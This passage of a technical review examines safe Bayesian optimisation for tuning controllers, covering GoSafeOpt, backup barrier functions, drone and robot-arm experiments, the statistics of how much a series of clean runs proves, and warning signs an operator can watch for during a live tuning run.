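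| GoSafeOpt, simulated arm following a path | 4 | 200 | none | considerably better |
| GoSafeOpt, real arm following a path | 3 | 50 | none | considerably better |

On the pendulum, Baumann and colleagues ran SafeOpt for 20 tests and then spent another 100 learning where the backups worked. In the global search, GoSafe stopped most trials early but eventually found a second safe region. The improvement there was small, considering that it took more than 100 extra tests. Constrained expected improvement, which allows failures, found a similar setting after 28 tests with ten failures in one run, and after 18 tests with seven failures in another.

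The simulated reaching task is the clearest evidence that GoSafeOpt can find safe regions separated from its starting point. The arm had six state variables, and a grid search in the simulator had shown that the safe settings formed separate regions. Over 20 runs, GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the optimum found by the grid search. SafeOpt hardly improved on its seed, which was already close to the best setting in its region. About four in 4,000 GoSafeOpt tests were unsafe, all during the local search, so the backups did not cause them.

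In the simulated path-following task, which has seven state variables, constrained expected improvement performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but made more than 15 unsafe tests on average.

The real arm, a Franka Emika Panda, had to follow a path near a wall. Sukhija and colleagues tuned its stiffness in three directions, starting at 0.6 times the manufacturer's reference values and allowing up to 1.2 times. They measured the state 250 times a second and checked 100 times a second whether to switch to the backup. In at least one trial, the backup turned the arm away from the wall. GoSafeOpt chose the maximum stiffness in two directions and followed the path more accurately than the manufacturer's controller.

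The experiment could not establish that the real arm had separate safe regions, so the global search may only have reached a good setting faster than SafeOpt's gradual expansion would have. No run failed, but three runs are too few to rule out rare failures.

None of these experiments followed the safety theorems exactly. Both teams used constant multipliers, and Sukhija and colleagues replaced the switching rule with distance limits derived from the kernel. They chose ranges for these settings in a simulator and refined most of them in controlled tests on the real arm.

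The number of local tests run before switching to the global search also matters. In a one-parameter example, five worked better than ten. With only one local test at a time, the global search failed too, and the algorithm remained at a poor setting.

### Backup controllers that use a model

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt test where a backup works. If engineers have equations for the system's motion, a computer can predict this instead. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, backup control barrier functions. The method starts with a small set of states in which a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. Another state counts as recoverable if the backup would bring the system from there into that set within a fixed time, without violating a limit on the way. The method then changes each intended command as little as possible to keep the state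 recoverable, so it can correct a controller without ending the trial.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (October 2026) enlarges the set of recoverable states while the system is running. An optimiser could use such a method to protect its trials while testing settings on either side of a gap between safe regions. The protection depends on how accurately the equations describe the system, whereas GoSafeOpt needs no equations but has to collect its backups through tests.

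The method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) learns the system's equations during operation and explores as many safe controllers as it can, but it still can't reach any that require first running a possibly unsafe one.

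## Checking that a run was safe

The evidence that safe tuning works on real systems comes from a few published experiments. Most had no unsafe tests, but a run can also avoid them because the problem was easy or the operator was lucky.

### The record on machines and patients

The drone experiments are among the best documented. In the first, Berkenkamp and colleagues made 30 flights without an unsafe test.

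In a later experiment with the more sophisticated controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues defined safety only by the drone's tracking error. The algorithm classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, but these make the drone react so aggressively that it amplifies measurement noise. The researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. They explain that performance drops abruptly when the drone crashes, which violates the model's smoothness assumption. After they added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, the search stayed safe.

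The drone then learned to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, with limits on angular velocity and tracking error. Starting from those data, the algorithm raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second. The paper reports no violations in either experiment.

There is less evidence of SafeOpt's safety in medicine. Sui and colleagues tested it for up to 300 iterations on recordings from injured rats, covering 126 electrode configurations, so no animal received a stimulus that SafeOpt had chosen. The experimenters had also fitted the kernel to existing recordings, which a live run would not have at the start. Tests on patients used other algorithms, StageOpt and HdSafeBO, under medical supervision.

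| Experiment | What the algorithm tuned | Model settings | Tests | Unsafe tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, simple controller | 2 gains | multiplier 2, length scale 0.05 | 30 | none |
| Drone, safety defined by tracking error | 2 parameters | length scale 0.05 | stopped early | a serious crash |
| Drone, with a limit on angular velocity | 2 parameters | length scales 0.05 and 0.2 | no count given | none |
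| Rats, recorded data | 4 electrode coordinates | kernel fitted to earlier stimulations | up to 300 | no count given |
| Tetraplegic patient, StageOpt | stimulation patterns | model of pairwise comparisons | 564 | none |
| Paraplegic patient, HdSafeBO | stimulation settings | compressed inputs, upper-bound rule | 441 | 3 |

The particle accelerator runs and the GoSafe robot experiments add more evidence, but also from only a few runs per system.

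Stenger and colleagues surveyed 110 papers in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller on real hardware. Only 16 used safe exploration, while 57 used the method without any extension. Of the 16, six worked with laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones, and five with industrial or scientific machines. None of the survey's 17 medical papers used safe exploration. The survey doesn't include the two patients in the table.

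In a September 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues find that most practical applications of safe tuning set the multiplier to a constant, usually 2 or 3. Many also fix the kernel settings before the run, most often choosing a Matérn kernel with short length scales. Stenger and colleagues note that it isn't always clear how to choose these settings when the function is truly unknown.

In 2019, Wischnewski and colleagues adjusted the acceleration limit in an autonomous racing car's path planner. According to the review, they reported safety violations and attributed them to wrong GP settings. The review doesn't give the number of violations or how many tests they occurred in.

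The review lists the racing-car study among those that used a multiplier of 2, a Matérn kernel with short length scales, and fixed settings. That study had violations, while the first drone run used the same setup and had none, so the setup alone doesn't make a run safe. Stenger and colleagues present fixed settings as a response to such violations. Fixing the settings stops the algorithm from fitting a dangerous length scale during the run, but a value that is wrong at the start stays wrong. The review doesn't report whether the racing-car team fixed its settings before or after the violations.

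### What a series of clean runs can prove

Suppose each run has the same probability $p$ of containing at least one unsafe test, and the runs are independent. The probability that $n$ runs are all clean is then $(1-p)^n$. If this is below 5%, so many clean runs would be surprising, and one can reject that value of $p$ at 95% confidence. The highest violation rate still compatible with $n$ clean runs is

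$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 clean runs this is $1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 0.139$, or about 14%. The next table gives other cases.

| Independent clean runs | Highest compatible violation rate per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. If one run contains a violation, supporting a rate of 1% takes 473 runs instead of 299.

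Twenty runs without an unsafe test are weak evidence that a method is safe, because even a method with a known problem can often produce them. In the simulations with a multiplier of 2, about 4% of runs contained an unsafe test. At that rate, 20 runs would all be free of unsafe tests 45% of the time.

Collecting 299 runs is possible for some machines. At 30 five-second flights per run, the drone would need 8,970 flights, or about 12.5 hours in the air, plus time to change batteries and reposition it. Each run would have to restart from the seed with an empty model. For a patient whose treatment takes ten weeks to tune, 299 runs would take 57 years. A claim of 1% in medicine therefore has to rest on evidence for the assumptions.

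### Why tests within a run are not independent

The StageOpt patient had 564 trials, none of them unsafe, but these count as a single clean run because they all came from one patient and one model. A single clean run is compatible with a violation rate of up to 95% per run. The trials would limit the violation rate to about 0.5% per trial only if they were independent.

Tests in the same run share the kernel, the multiplier, the threshold and the machine. If the length scale is too long, it is too long in every test, and a lack of violations may only mean that the search hasn't yet reached a region where this error leads to an unsafe test. The algorithm also uses earlier results to choose each test. It may run ten tests close to the seed, where almost nothing can go wrong, and then a single risky one.

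For example, suppose one machine in ten becomes unstable just beyond the settings an engineer would normally try, and SafeOpt with the engineer's usual kernel always crosses that edge within 30 tests. Ten clean runs of 30 tests, each on a different machine, give 300 clean tests. Someone who treats the tests as independent would conclude that the risk per test is below 1%. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten machines was the unstable kind, and the next machine may still be one.

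A run can be risky even if the failure rate per test is correct. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that a constant multiplier roughly limits the failure probability of each test, not of the whole run. If every test has an independent 1% risk of failure, a run of 30 tests has a 26% chance of at least one.

Separate runs can also depend on each other. The drone's faster flights started from the circle experiment's data, and the circle experiment had reused kernel settings from the experiment before it, so these were not independent trials.

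What differs between the runs also matters. Twenty runs on one drone, each with fresh noise and an empty model, test whether the algorithm is safe on that drone. They provide little evidence about a drone with a different motor. One run on each of 20 drones estimates the average risk for that type of drone, but could miss a single drone on which most runs would fail. SafeOpt's theorem guarantees a low failure rate on every function that meets its assumptions, so testing it requires many functions and many runs on each.

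### Checking the assumptions before the results

Checking a run starts with a list of every setting that affects safety, showing when and why the experimenters fixed each one. The list should include the threshold, seed, kernel, length scales, prior variance, noise level and multiplier, as well as the norm bound or slope limit if the method uses one. A physical limit or a measurement from earlier safe operation is good evidence for a value, but its usual use in earlier systems is good evidence only if those systems resemble this one.

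The first drone paper does fairly well by this standard. Berkenkamp and colleagues give reasons for the length scale and the noise level, but no comparable reason for the multiplier of 2. Such constants are common, so a claim of safety "by the theorem" needs checking even if the paper's proof is correct.

Choosing settings after looking at the test data weakens the evidence for safety. If an engineer tries five length scales in a simulator and reports the one that caused no violations, those simulations are not an independent check of it. The engineer has to test that length scale on new simulated systems. The record should also include all preliminary tests on the real machine, even those that failed.

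It also helps to check whether the search range contained unsafe settings. In the drone experiment, it included gains that certainly cause a crash, so the 30 safe flights are some evidence that the optimiser was cautious. But if 95% of the settings in a range are safe, 30 settings picked at random will all be safe 21% of the time. Stenger and colleagues recommend comparing every optimiser with Sobol sampling, which spreads tests evenly over the range without using a model. In a simulator, this shows what share of the settings is unsafe, but it would be reckless on a real machine.

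### Repeating the run in simulation

Real machines rarely allow enough runs, so most of the statistical evidence has to come from simulated functions. A useful test has three kinds:

1. Functions that satisfy every assumption, to check that the software keeps the guarantee when it should.
2. Functions with a shorter length scale, a steeper slope or stronger noise than the user entered, to see how quickly safety fails.
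3. A realistic simulation of the machine, including the settings at which it becomes unstable.

The theorem limits how often the algorithm fails from one particular seed, so the tester should repeat the run on each function many times, with the same seed and settings but new noise. In the original SafeOpt experiment, Sui and colleagues instead averaged the results over many different seeds. That average measures how the algorithm performs from typical starting points, but not how often it fails from any one of them.

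The results should include the worst function as well as the average. In one figure, Fiedler and colleagues plot a performance curve for each function alongside the overall average. Violation rates should also be shown for each function, because a method that fails half the time on two functions out of 100 and never on the others has an average rate of only 1%.

With few repetitions, though, the worst function may look worst only by chance. Suppose the true rate is 1% on each of 100 functions and the tester runs each function 20 times. There is then an 82% chance that at least one function shows two or more violations, an apparent rate of at least 10%. To check, the tester can run the worst function several hundred more times with new noise and estimate its rate from those runs alone.

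Safety results should include the number of runs with a violation and the size of the largest violation. For performance, Stenger and colleagues advise reporting the median over runs and the range of the middle half, because a few extreme runs can distort an average. These statistics can hide rare violations. If 4% of runs contain a violation, the median number of violations per run is zero, and so are both ends of the range.

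### Checking what the numbers measure

An algorithm that tests only the seed will never test an unsafe setting, so a violation rate is hard to interpret unless we also know how many runs never expanded beyond the seed. If 70 of 100 runs stay at the seed and three of the others test an unsafe setting, the violation rate is 3% overall but 10% among the runs that explored. The 10% figure is the better guide for someone whose run has just begun to expand.

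The tester should also count violations using the true values, which a simulation provides for every test. Papers differ on whether "safe" refers to true values or to noisy readings. Stenger and colleagues use the readings, while SafeOpt's theorem is about the true values.

After a real run, repeating a doubtful setting can help show whether it was safe. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the readings at a setting average 0.05 above the threshold, it takes 11 readings to conclude with 95% confidence that the true value is above it. If the setting is unsafe, every repetition is another unsafe test, so this check is suitable only where a small violation does no damage.

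Stenger and colleagues recommend publishing data on how the system moved during the tests, as well as the scores. For the drone, a plot of angular velocity could reveal oscillations that the tracking error hides.

Finally, a performance comparison should give each method the same number of tests and the same starting seeds. Tests used to choose the settings count towards that number. If one method used 20 tests to find a length scale and then ran for 30 more, its result should be compared with another method's result after 50. Stenger and colleagues also ask for comparable effort in tuning the competing methods.

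The best single reading is a poor measure of success. If a search tests the same setting 30 times and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest reading will be about 0.2 above the true value on average, so the search will seem to have found an improvement even though the setting never changed. Stenger and colleagues recommend choosing the tested setting with the best model estimate instead. In a safe search, that setting is worth measuring again before reporting the gain.

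### Warning signs during a live run

An operator can notice some wrong assumptions before they cause harm by comparing each reading with the model's prediction. The model makes this prediction before the test, with a standard deviation that combines its own uncertainty and the noise. If the model is right, a reading has a 0.27% chance of falling more than three standard deviations from the prediction. In a run of 30 tests, the chance of at least one such reading is about 8%, but the chance of two or more is only 0.3%.

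Readings can also contradict the assumed limits on slope and measurement error. For example, if the slope is at most 3 and measurement errors are at most 0.1, readings from two settings 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.5. If they differ by 0.7, at least one of the two limits is wrong, and any setting the algorithm certified using them is in doubt.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Sensible response |
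|---|---|---|
| One reading is more than three standard deviations from the prediction | chance, or a model that is too confident | Return to the seed and check the equipment before testing anything new. |
| A second such reading follows | too long a length scale, or too low a noise level or prior variance | End the run, and choose more cautious settings before starting again. |
| Two readings differ by more than the slope and noise limits allow | a wrong slope or noise limit | Stop, correct the limit and recompute the whole safe set. |
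| A reading falls below the threshold | noise, or an unsafe setting | Retreat to a setting with a wide margin, and exclude the doubtful one and its neighbours. |
| Readings at the seed drift over time | wear, warming or a changed environment | Stop relying on old readings, and check that the seed is still safe. |
| One test greatly enlarges the safe set | a length scale that is too long, or a borrowed measurement | Continue in small steps instead of testing the far edge next. |
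| The safe set does not grow | wide bounds, a strict threshold or a real edge | Test the seed again or accept the current best setting. |
| The machine shakes, heats up or sounds wrong while the readings stay good | a harm that the safety function does not measure | Stop, and add a limit on a quantity that captures the problem. |

The operator may have to exclude a doubtful setting by hand, because the 2015 version of SafeOpt never removes one from the safe set.

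If the safe set doesn't grow, the operator should loosen the settings only on evidence from outside the run, such as a measured noise level lower than the one entered.

Changing the settings starts a new run with its own assumptions, but the old run should stay in the record. Suppose a laboratory abandons two runs after violations, changes the length scale and then reports 20 runs without a violation. If the claim is about the final length scale, those 20 runs support a violation rate of at most 14%. If it is about how the laboratory chooses settings, the two abandoned runs count as well, and two runs with violations out of 22 are compatible with a rate of up to 26%.
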